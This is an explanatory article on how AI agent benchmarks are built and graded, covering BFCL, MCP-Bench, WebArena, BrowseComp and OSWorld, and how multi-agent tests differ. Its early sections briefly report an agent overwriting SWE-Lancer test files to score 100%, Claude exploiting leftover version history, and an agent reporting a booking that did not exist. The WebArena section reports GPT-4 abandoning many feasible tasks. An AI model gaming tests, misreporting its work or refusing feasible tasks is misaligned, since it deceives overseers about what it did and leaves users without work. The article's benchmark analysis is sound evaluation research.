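# How tool-use benchmarks measure AI agents, and how tests of agents acting together differ

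## What a benchmark for AI agents consists of

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, gets the result, and chooses again until it stops. People use agents to repair software, search the web, answer customers and do office work. Researchers build benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether the agent did each one.

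Nearly all of these benchmarks test one agent at a time. But companies also deploy agents in teams, and agents belonging to different people can interact in the same software, so some researchers have begun to test agents acting together. These tests measure something different because the outcome depends on every agent, including what information each has about the others and how it predicts they will act.

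### The agent loop

Suppose a dental clinic connects an agent to its booking system, and a receptionist types a request to move Ana Ruiz's cleaning to the first free slot on Thursday. A run might go like this:

1. The model requests `find_appointments(patient="Ana Ruiz")`. The booking system returns one entry: number 4471, a cleaning, Tuesday at 10:00.
2. The model requests `free_slots(day="Thursday", kind="cleaning")`. The system returns 09:30 and 14:00.
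3. The model requests `move_appointment(id=4471, to="Thursday 09:30")`. The system returns a confirmation.
4. The model writes that the appointment is now on Thursday at 09:30 and makes no further request, so the run ends.

Each request from the model is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. The model only produces text, so a program around it reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

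The run leaves behind a transcript and a changed booking system, in which entry 4471 should now read Thursday 09:30 and every other entry should be unchanged. The transcript may not match what is in the system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database may hold no reservation.

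### Tasks, environment, harness and grader

A benchmark has four parts. The task set contains the requests, each with a criterion for success. The environment is the software world the agent acts in, made up of data, tools and rules for how that world changes. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. The grader is the procedure that determines whether a run succeeded.

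A flaw in any part of a benchmark can distort its scores. A task may be impossible as written, and Anthropic treats a task as probably broken if a strong model fails it in every one of many attempts. An environment may leak information that helps the agent. Anthropic's staff saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could overwrite the test files in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, and score 100% without solving anything.

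*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines an agent as a pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness. The harness consists of three procedures: one builds the text the model reads at each step, one carries out the model's action and updates the record, and one determines when to stop. The score depends on both the model and the harness, but leaderboards usually name only the model.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, changing the harness often affects the score more than switching between models of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models, all in the standard harness, scored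 within 4.9 points of one another.

Results vary between runs even when nothing in the setup changes. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all published harness comparisons rest on single runs. They tested seven models with three harnesses on software repair tasks, then repeated runs without changing anything as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness did differ, by as much as 14 points, but a harness that did better with one model did worse with another.

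Zhang and colleagues wrote that a grid of models and harnesses would count against their view if the choice of model changed scores more than the choice of harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a small grid of this kind, with three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explains 2.7% of the variance in outcomes, the harness 0.3%, and the individual task 32%. Wang and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the variance to the harness and its fit to the model combined. But they averaged over tasks before dividing up the variance, which removes task difficulty from the total, and their models were fairly small.

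So the strong claim looks wrong for coding agents, at least on this evidence. The weaker claim, that nobody can properly interpret a score without knowing the harness, still holds. The harness also affects cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

### What graders check

In the clinic example, a grader could compare the tool calls with a stored list, read the final message, inspect the booking system, review every step the agent took, or have another language model judge the transcript. Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means the agent did the task. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed did not meet this condition.

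Comparing the agent's call with a reference call suits short tasks with one right request. A plain text comparison would fail an agent for writing 9:30 where the reference has 09:30. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by running the call and counting it as right if it causes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. The method still fails an agent that completes the task by an unlisted route, for instance by cancelling the cleaning and booking a new one.

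Checking the final answer works when the task has a short, fixed answer, but exact comparison can reject correct answers. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, that rejected 96.12 because the reference value was 96.124991…. After a researcher fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Loose matching can accept wrong answers. For example, a search for the word "Thursday" passes both a reply that no slot exists on Thursday and a reply that lists every day of the week.

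A state-based check compares the environment after the run with the state that success should produce, and ignores what the agent wrote. The designer has to foresee every acceptable end state. The check must also cover what should have stayed the same, or it will miss errors such as deleting another patient's appointment. If the correct end state is the same as the starting state, an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were of this type because the agent should refuse the request. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks, and so outscored an agent built on GPT-4o.

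Running tests on the agent's code is similar to a state-based check, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the tests. KernelBench, which covers code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shapes or memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

None of these methods examines how the agent reached its result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked runs that τ-bench had counted as successes for violations along the way, such as misstating the company's policy or reporting an action the agent had not taken. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. These figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested, although the researchers examined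 131 cases by hand.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more mechanical method, comparing the private facts each tool received with a list, made in advance, of the ones it needed. Nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 on task success in the synthetic workflows, but all of them passed private facts to tools that didn't need them, most often in support tickets.

Checking the path an agent takes can mark it down for a good idea. Anthropic found that tests requiring particular steps in a particular order are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designer had not thought of. A list of forbidden acts, like the one in *ToolPrivacyBench*, mostly avoids this problem, unlike a list of required steps.

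When a program can't do the checking, designers use a language model as a judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), for example, has a model label each step of a computer-use run by the subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress. Judges that agree well with people overall can still differ in how often they pass failed runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 runs. All four agreed substantially with the humans. But one wrongly passed 2 of the 56 runs that the humans had failed, while another wrongly passed about 18% of them, so the same agent would score higher under the second judge.

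*BabelJudge* (2026) lists the blind spots that are peculiar to agent runs: judges may prefer the longer run, overlook a call to a tool that does not exist, or overlook a wrong argument. A designer who has measured a judge's errors can at least correct for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends an old formula from medical screening, which in this setting reads

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f},$$

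where $q$ is the share of runs that the judge passes, $f$ the share of bad runs that it passes, $t$ the share of good runs that it passes, and $p$ the estimated true success rate. If a judge passes half of all runs, with $f = 0.18$ and $t = 0.9$, the estimate is 44%.

### From single calls to lasting environments

Benchmarks of this kind took shape in 2023. API-Bank appeared in April with 73 working functions and 314 dialogues, and tested whether a model could call a known function, search for an unknown one, and plan a chain of calls. In August, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a web shop. Each environment had its own measure, so *AgentBench* rescaled the scores to average 1 across the models in each. On that scale GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the commercial models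 averaged 2.15 and the open ones 0.51. Most unfinished runs had used up their turns or become repetitive. Newer models have long since surpassed these results, but the environments are still used, for instance in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026). Hu and colleagues describe a shift since then from isolated calls to environments that keep their state, where an early mistake changes what the agent finds many steps later.

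### One agent and several

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey, write the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, such as the full contents of the booking system. The agent does not see the state. It receives an observation $o_t$, such as the two free slots, and takes an action $a_t$. Leaving aside any rewards along the way, its history is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, and its policy $\pi$ turns that history into probabilities for the next action:

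$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The last part of the model is a reward function. In a benchmark, the grader supplies the reward, usually once, at the end of the task. Because the environment and the grader stay fixed, the expected score $J(\pi)$ depends only on the agent's policy $\pi$, so a leaderboard can list one score for each agent.

A second player does not necessarily change that. In AgentBench's card game, every model plays against a baseline program that Liu and colleagues supplied. The program's moves are in effect part of $P$, and the win rate is still a score for the one model under test.

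Things change once several policies can vary. The standard model of several actors with a common goal is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Actor $i$ has its own observations, its own history $h_{i,t}$ and its own actions. The state changes with the joint action, and all actors receive one shared reward:

$$a_{i,t} \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_{i,t}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t}), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t}).$$

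The expected score is now $J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, which is a score for the whole group. An individual agent has a score only with respect to a specific set of other agents.

Researchers commonly test a model either with copies of itself, called self-play, or with different partners, called cross-play. The results can be completely different. Suppose two agents must choose the same meeting room, A or B, without exchanging messages. Model X always picks A and model Y always picks B. Each scores 100% in self-play, but they score zero when paired with each other. If the agents must instead take different rooms, the copies always fail and the mixed pair always succeeds, even though neither model's ability to book rooms has changed.

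The last step is to replace the shared reward with a separate reward, $R_i$, for each actor. The actors' interests can then differ, and the group no longer has an obvious score. A designer can report the sum of the rewards, the smallest reward, or the reward of one actor under test, and these choices can rank the same agents differently. The survey by Li and colleagues concludes that existing environments are poorly suited to any multi-agent setting.

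### What "multi-agent" can mean

People use the word "multi-agent" for situations that have little in common, often for a team that one designer builds for one goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more model-driven agents that share an environment, with rules for who communicates with whom and how they coordinate their work. A single model that reviews its own output does not qualify, because everything still happens in one loop. API-Bank had already used a team of this kind to write training data. Four ChatGPT agents in sequence invented subject areas, functions, user requests and calls, and a fifth threw out about a third of the results. The designer of such a team chooses all the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and can adjust them to one another. Teams differ mainly in whether one agent directs the rest.

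Separate agents can have compatible tasks without being designed to work together. For example, two engineers might each send a coding agent into the same repository to add a feature. The agents have no conflict of interest, because both features can work, but either agent can break the other's work by editing the same lines. Cross-play is the natural test for this case because neither engineer chooses the other's agent.

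Agents can also have different interests. When one agent buys for its owner and another sells, a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. The share of negotiations that end in a deal is a poor measure of skill here, because a buyer's agent that accepts any price will close every sale. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if they all do.

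## Function calls and API chains: from the Berkeley leaderboard to MCP-Bench

The simplest tests of tool use involve only one agent. A model reads a request and descriptions of some functions, then writes a call, which a program checks. Longer tests require a chain of calls, in which later calls use the results of earlier ones.

### From live services to a parser

API-Bank's 73 functions were few enough for its researchers to build and run themselves. ToolBench, which came out a few months later, used real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolBench has 3,451 tools in 49 domains. The title of the paper that introduced ToolBench refers to more than 16,000 APIs, a higher number because one tool can bundle several APIs.

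A collection that size was hard to keep working because other companies ran the services. An API could change its replies or shut down between two runs, so a model could fail a task it had passed the day before. He, Dai and colleagues (2026) drew on the same marketplace for *TRAJECT-Bench* and had to discard APIs that returned errors and rewrite vague descriptions. According to *TinyLLM* (2025), StableToolBench simulates the APIs to remove this variation.

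*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this trouble by using a program to compare the structure of each call with stored answers instead of running the call. The benchmark can therefore cover thousands of functions without anyone having to host them.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a guide to running part of the benchmark, prints one item in full. Someone has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model gets a description of one function, with three required parameters:

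```
calc_binomial_probability
    n    integer    the number of trials
    k    integer    the number of successes
    p    float      the probability of success
```

The correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Suppose that a model writes `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60)` instead.

The checker turns a call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. It then compares the tree with the function's description and the stored answer:

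1. The name must match exactly, including capital letters.
2. Every required parameter must be present, and the call may not contain parameters that the function lacks.
3. Each value must have the right type.
4. Each value must be on the list of permitted values for that parameter.

The wrong call fails at the last step, because 60 is not a permitted value of `p`. A call with the same arguments in another order passes, since *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes the comparison as structural and not a match of text strings. (BFCL put this particular item in a group that it graded by running the function, which returns about 0.0013 here. The tree comparison gives the same verdict on both calls.)

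The checker's weak point is its list of permitted values, which has to include every acceptable form of an argument, such as both "New York" and "New York, NY" for a city. *Switchcraft* (2026) also documents correct calls that the checker rejected because their arguments contained nested structures. API-Bank runs the call, so it needs a working function instead of a list.

Some requests need several calls. A request for the weather in Oslo and Lima needs two, and the model can issue them together because neither depends on the other. BFCL's term for these is "parallel calls". *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses BFCL items and gives credit only if every required call is present with the right arguments, so a model that looks up only Oslo gets no credit.

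In other items, none of the available functions fits the request, such as when the die question comes with only a currency converter. The model should then explain the problem or reply without a call, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which reports a Polish model's results. A model that does nothing passes all of these items, as it does the refusal tasks in τ-bench, so a high score in this category means little by itself.

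### What the later versions of BFCL added

The second version of BFCL added functions and requests contributed by users. The third added conversations, which make up 1,000 of its 4,951 items according to *LoopTool* (2025). In these conversations the functions do run, inside a simulated system, and the grader checks the system's state at the end of each turn. The *bfcl v3* guide from EvalScope, a testing framework, lists harder variants in which the user leaves out a necessary detail, a necessary function is missing, or the model has to find what it needs in a long context. According to EvalScope, the fourth version added web search, memory and a test of how sensitive the model is to format.

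When Patil and colleagues presented the benchmark in 2025, the best models did very well on one-off calls but still had trouble with long conversations, remembering context and deciding when not to act.

Conversations also brought in a common problem with state-based checks, which can fail a run over a difference that doesn't matter. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 runs of one model, MiniMax-M2.7, on the fourth version and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. In a batch of 50 multi-turn tasks, the grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the state did not match. Some of those 20 runs had left out an action, but others differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

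Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark as a remedy, so they have an interest in finding faults. *Forethought* (2026) describes what looks like the same review, with three annotators and the same 89 hours of work, and does not claim that the annotators were independent of the system under test. The 20% error rate is therefore a rough figure, but an error rate that large would still be enough to obscure a lead of a few points.

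BFCL was still a common benchmark in the summer of 2026, but two papers that both report a "BFCL v4" result can have tested quite different things. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, from August, used 309 items from that version, all from the single-turn categories that strong models had mostly mastered a year earlier.

A high score on tidy requests also may not predict performance on untidy ones. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues) bases its conversations on how people really write, spreading their intentions over several messages and mixing questions with small talk. None of the 57 models tested got more than 15% right.

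### When calls depend on one another

In the weather example, a mistake about Oslo doesn't affect the call about Lima. In a chain, though, later calls use the results of earlier ones. To find the average salary in the Oslo office, an agent might have to look up the office's number, use it to fetch the staff list, and pass the list to a function that averages the salaries. If the office number is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if the later calls are perfectly formed.

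*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi et al., 2026) creates tasks of this kind by converting database queries into sequences of API calls. The queries come from BIRD-SQL, an existing collection that pairs questions from people with queries that answer them. The conversion produced over 2,500 working tools on 11 databases, with reference call sequences and verified answers. The tools are live in that an agent can run them, but the data behind them is fixed, which avoids much of ToolBench's trouble with outside services. The ten models tested completed between 7% and 47% of the tasks. Letting models act in a loop, reading each result before making the next call, raised the top figure only to 50%.

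Simple arithmetic shows how low scores on chains could arise from good scores on single calls. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the task requires all of them, then

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^n, \qquad 0.95^{12} \approx 0.54.$$

An agent that gets 95% of single steps right would finish a 12-step task about 54% of the time. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.6% of the steps right.

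Independence here means that success at one step leaves the chance of success at the next unchanged. Without that assumption the general formula is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1}),$$

where $S_i$ means that step $i$ succeeds. The result can then differ a lot from 54%. If the same 5% of runs go wrong at every step, 95% of runs succeed from start to finish. If every failure falls in a different run, only 40% do. The arithmetic also leaves no room for an agent that notices an error and repairs it.

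Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes software for working with APIs. They generated 13 artificial worlds, each a set of APIs with data behind them, and built 467 tasks from them, of which 241 are single subtasks and 226 are chains of up to 20 subtasks. A task typically starts with a failure, such as a nightly job that failed because its access token expired. The error message gives the address that issues a new token. The agent has to renew the token, fetch a reading from the right version of the API, and report the value with its reference number.

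A run passes only if it satisfies two checks. The first looks for a distinctive value that only the correct route returns, and traces it to the API response that contained it. The second compares the agent's final answer with the reference field by field. Wan and colleagues could publish all the answers because the agent must have obtained the value through real calls, but developers can still train later models on the solutions.

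Nineteen models attempted every task five times. They passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains. The 74% excludes two worlds with long runs of chains that no model ever passed, where the grader checks for steps the instruction does not mention. Including those worlds lowers it to 61%. The models differed much more in how often they passed all five attempts than in how often they passed at least one.

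If success on each subtask had been independent of the others, the models would have passed only 41% of those chains. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, so it would have passed about 35% of 20-subtask chains under that assumption, but it passed 72.7%.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that a model that handles one part of a world tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster. The second is that a chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier subtasks on which that one depends. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain used 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so many of these chains are in practice shorter than 20 subtasks. Nobody has yet separated the two effects, and the result is weak evidence about chains in which every step is necessary. It does show that raising a single-step score to the twentieth power can give a bad forecast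 of success on a 20-subtask chain.

In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent put the data into the right state but then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Two worlds account for 167 of those 169 runs, so the pattern may reflect particular tasks more than a general tendency of agents.

### MCP-Bench

While APIFlow-Bench's agents work in one invented world at a time, *MCP-Bench* uses real services. It reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to models. Wang and colleagues connected 28 servers with 250 tools in all, on subjects from finance to medicine. BioMCP, a biomedical server, has 35 tools, while several others have one.

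OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks by finding chains in which one tool's output can serve as another's input, then composing a request around each chain. An automatic filter dropped requests that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 for usefulness. o4-mini then rewrote the remaining requests in vaguer language, without naming any tools, and people checked the results. Of the 104 resulting tasks, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three.

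In one request, a user wants to know why melanoma patients with a certain mutation become resistant to treatment, and asks for influential papers, trials that are recruiting, side effects reported to the US drug regulator and several other things, all with real identifiers. The agent has up to 20 rounds and can make several calls in each. The benchmark also attaches ten extra servers to every task, so the agent must pick the right tools from among more than 100 irrelevant ones.

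MCP-Bench uses simple rules to check whether each tool exists, whether the arguments have the required form and whether the call ran without an error. For everything else, o4-mini acts as judge. It reads the trace of the run, the original detailed version of the task and the analysis of which calls depend on which. It then scores the run from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as whether the agent fulfilled the task and whether evidence supports the answer. It does this five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the scores are averaged. The result is a judge's estimate of quality, so a score of 0.7 does not mean the agent completed 70% of the tasks.

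These are results for five of the 20 models in Wang and colleagues:

| Model | Arguments in valid form | Task fulfilment | Parallelism and efficiency | Overall | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.677 | 0.339 | 0.749 | 78.9 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.641 | 0.359 | 0.715 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.3% | 0.549 | 0.355 | 0.678 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.394 | 0.272 | 0.595 | 21.8 |
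| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 0.261 | 0.141 | 0.428 | 155.6 |

Even weak models mostly write valid calls. Models differ more in how well they use those calls, and none did well at avoiding redundant calls or making independent calls in parallel. The overall score partly hides this because a quarter of it comes from rule checks that nearly every model passes. The judge's scores alone average about 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B.

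Wang and colleagues conclude that strong models' scores hold steady when a task spans several servers instead of one, while weak models' scores decline. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 scored the same in both settings, but Qwen3-235B, which they count among the steady models, fell by 0.053, more than Llama-3.1-8B, which fell by 0.023.

All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. In the most recent study of MCP benchmarks, from July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues examined the model judges that grade two others, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench. Experts disagreed with the judges' verdicts on 13.5% of 89 MCP-Atlas tasks and 30.5% of 95 LiveMCPBench tasks.

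They also ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had an independent 69% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, so the real runs varied at least that much. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, and the judge writes new criteria for each task every time. A single run of such a benchmark can't show which of two similar models is better.

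### Finding where a run went wrong

An overall score doesn't show whether an agent chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong arguments or misused a good reply. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 1,000 short tasks to separate some of these cases. In 750, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. In the other 250, the model should answer directly, although the same tools are available.

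Soni distinguishes four failures. A model may skip a tool it needs, call a tool but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or use a tool when it doesn't need one. A rule-based classifier and two model judges vote on the label for each run.

Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, with no failures in 86% of the tool-dependent tasks. It skipped calls in 12% of them and ignored the result in under 2%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result in 30% of the tasks. Soni reports that models also ignored results much more often in finance than in cybersecurity, with median rates of 12.2% and 0.7% by the rule-based labels. A model is likely to have seen share prices and market values before.

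The models differed more sharply on the direct questions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 9% of them correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, answered 98%. The Llama model called a tool on 78% of these questions, whether or not the tool was useful.

*TRAJECT-Bench* looks at whole sequences of calls. It has 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests. Some need a set of independent calls, and others need a chain, such as looking up airport codes and then passing one to a function that describes the airport. He and colleagues score several things separately:

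- whether the agent used exactly the tools in the reference sequence, and in the right order for a chain
- what share of the reference tools it used
- whether the arguments match

An agent that searches for hotels in the right city but on the wrong dates does well on the first two and badly on the last. To avoid penalising valid alternatives, He and colleagues removed tools that did the same job as others.

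Each request also has two versions, one that spells out what to do and one that only hints at it. Models had more trouble inferring the right tools from the indirect version. They also confused similar tools and picked tools without considering the parameters those tools need. The main bottleneck came when chains grew from short to medium length.

### Tools have no plans

In almost all of these benchmarks, the tools work as specified. *ToolFailBench* depends on this, because it counts distrust of a surprising price as an error on the grounds that the tool is correct by design. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) relaxed the assumption. It tested seven models with altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and conditions under which the tools run, and found that altered outputs reduced performance the most.

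Even a faulty tool differs from a second agent, because its reply depends on its code, its data and the call it receives. It has no goal of its own and does not choose a reply by predicting what the caller will do next. An agent that combines three MCP servers is coordinating software, so it does not have to negotiate its plan with them. That changes when a benchmark replaces apps with agents, as Gaia2 does.

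## Browsing and computer use: WebArena, BrowseComp and OSWorld

Most software people use has no list of functions for a model to call, only pages, buttons and menus. So researchers also test agents on websites and desktops built for people, where finding the right button is part of the task.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for sharing code, and a site where a shop owner manages a store. The copies run on open-source software and contain data sampled from real sites. The agent can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so the same kind of request appears more than once, with different names and sites.

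One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The agent receives the open tabs and the current page's address and content. The content can be HTML code, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a shortened text version of the page that lists each element's role and text. Each element also has a number, so if the tree lists `[1582] Add to Cart`, the agent presses that button by writing `click [1582]`. It can also type, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address.

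When the run ends, a program finds the newest post on the forum. It checks that the post's address is in the New York section and that the text contains "a car in NYC". This state-based check is loose, so it would also pass a post saying that nobody needs a car in NYC.

For tasks that ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for certain phrases, or has GPT-4 decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

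The best agent in 2023, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. Only half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the task unfinished, so even careful people would probably not score 100%.

About 4% of WebArena's tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list. Zhou and colleagues first told the agent to stop if it thought a task couldn't be done. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but it recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks, down from 78%.

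OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent reached 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025. Later scores are hard to compare because developers don't all use the same grader or give the agent the same help. *Surfer 2* (2025), for example, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and gave its agent extra instructions for each category of task. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes a harder set, WebChoreArena, with 532 longer and more tedious tasks on the same sites. OpenAI's published results for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, do not include WebArena.

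### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, consists of 1,266 questions with short answers. The agent looks for the answers on the open web rather than in an environment built for the benchmark.

BrowseComp's question writers started with a fact and described it through details that are hard to search for. One question asks for a paper from a particular language-technology conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College as an undergraduate and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed answer takes a few searches, but finding the right paper could mean looking up who wrote thousands of papers and where they studied.

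The benchmark doesn't specify the agent's inputs or actions. A typical harness offers one tool that searches and returns titles and extracts, and another that opens a page as text. A model then compares the agent's answer with the reference, which is easy because the answers are short. But writing questions backwards from an answer can't guarantee that only one answer fits, and the grader would reject a second paper that matched every clue.

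When BrowseComp launched, GPT-4o correctly answered 0.6% of its questions without browsing and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained for long searches, correctly answered 51.5%. People working without AI help gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours.

The best models now answer about nine in ten questions correctly. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are too close together and too near the maximum to show much about which model searches best. One model's score can vary by more than this between setups. In figures R&D World (2026) collected from the laboratories, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup.

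### OSWorld

OSWorld gives the agent a whole computer to use. XLANG Lab, a research group, released it in April 2024 with 369 tasks. One task is to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent receipts.

Each task starts from a saved copy of a virtual machine, with the same files and windows open every time. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the agent receives screenshots, and sometimes an accessibility tree, and responds with mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing. The run ends when the agent finishes, an application crashes or the steps run out. A script written for the task then inspects the machine; in the bookkeeping task, it compares the spreadsheet with a correct one.

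When OSWorld launched, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks, and people completed about 72%. XLANG Lab corrected many of the tasks in a revised version, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). By June 2026 the best models had passed the human figure. R&D World lists 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

It is unclear how much of this is skill with a mouse. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, found that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. About 10% of the tasks had errors that made them invalid.

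### OSWorld 2.0

The tasks in OSWorld were also short, taking a person about two minutes at the median. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person about 1.6 hours at the median. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim:

1. It reads a guide to the company's claims system.
2. It collects receipts from an email account and matches them with charges on a bank's website.
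3. It finds the employee's details in an earlier claim.
4. While it works, an email may arrive that changes what it should claim.
5. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user before submitting.

The agent works from screenshots. Claude models act through Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the other models write short Python commands that move the mouse and press keys. All of them can avoid much of the clicking by using code, files and direct requests to programs. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on these methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between them and the graphical interface.

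Scripts grade the final state against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. Models grade what scripts can't, such as whether an edited image looks right, and their grades make up 11.5% of the total score. The designers also looked for ways an agent could earn credit without completing the task. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route, a script that checked only the points along the way would also accept a driving route.

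The benchmark has two scores, and people often quote one without saying which. Suppose there are $N$ tasks. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $k$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ik}$ be that checkpoint's weight, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_{ik}\,c_{ik}, \qquad \text{binary score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{k} c_{ik}.$$

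The binary score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

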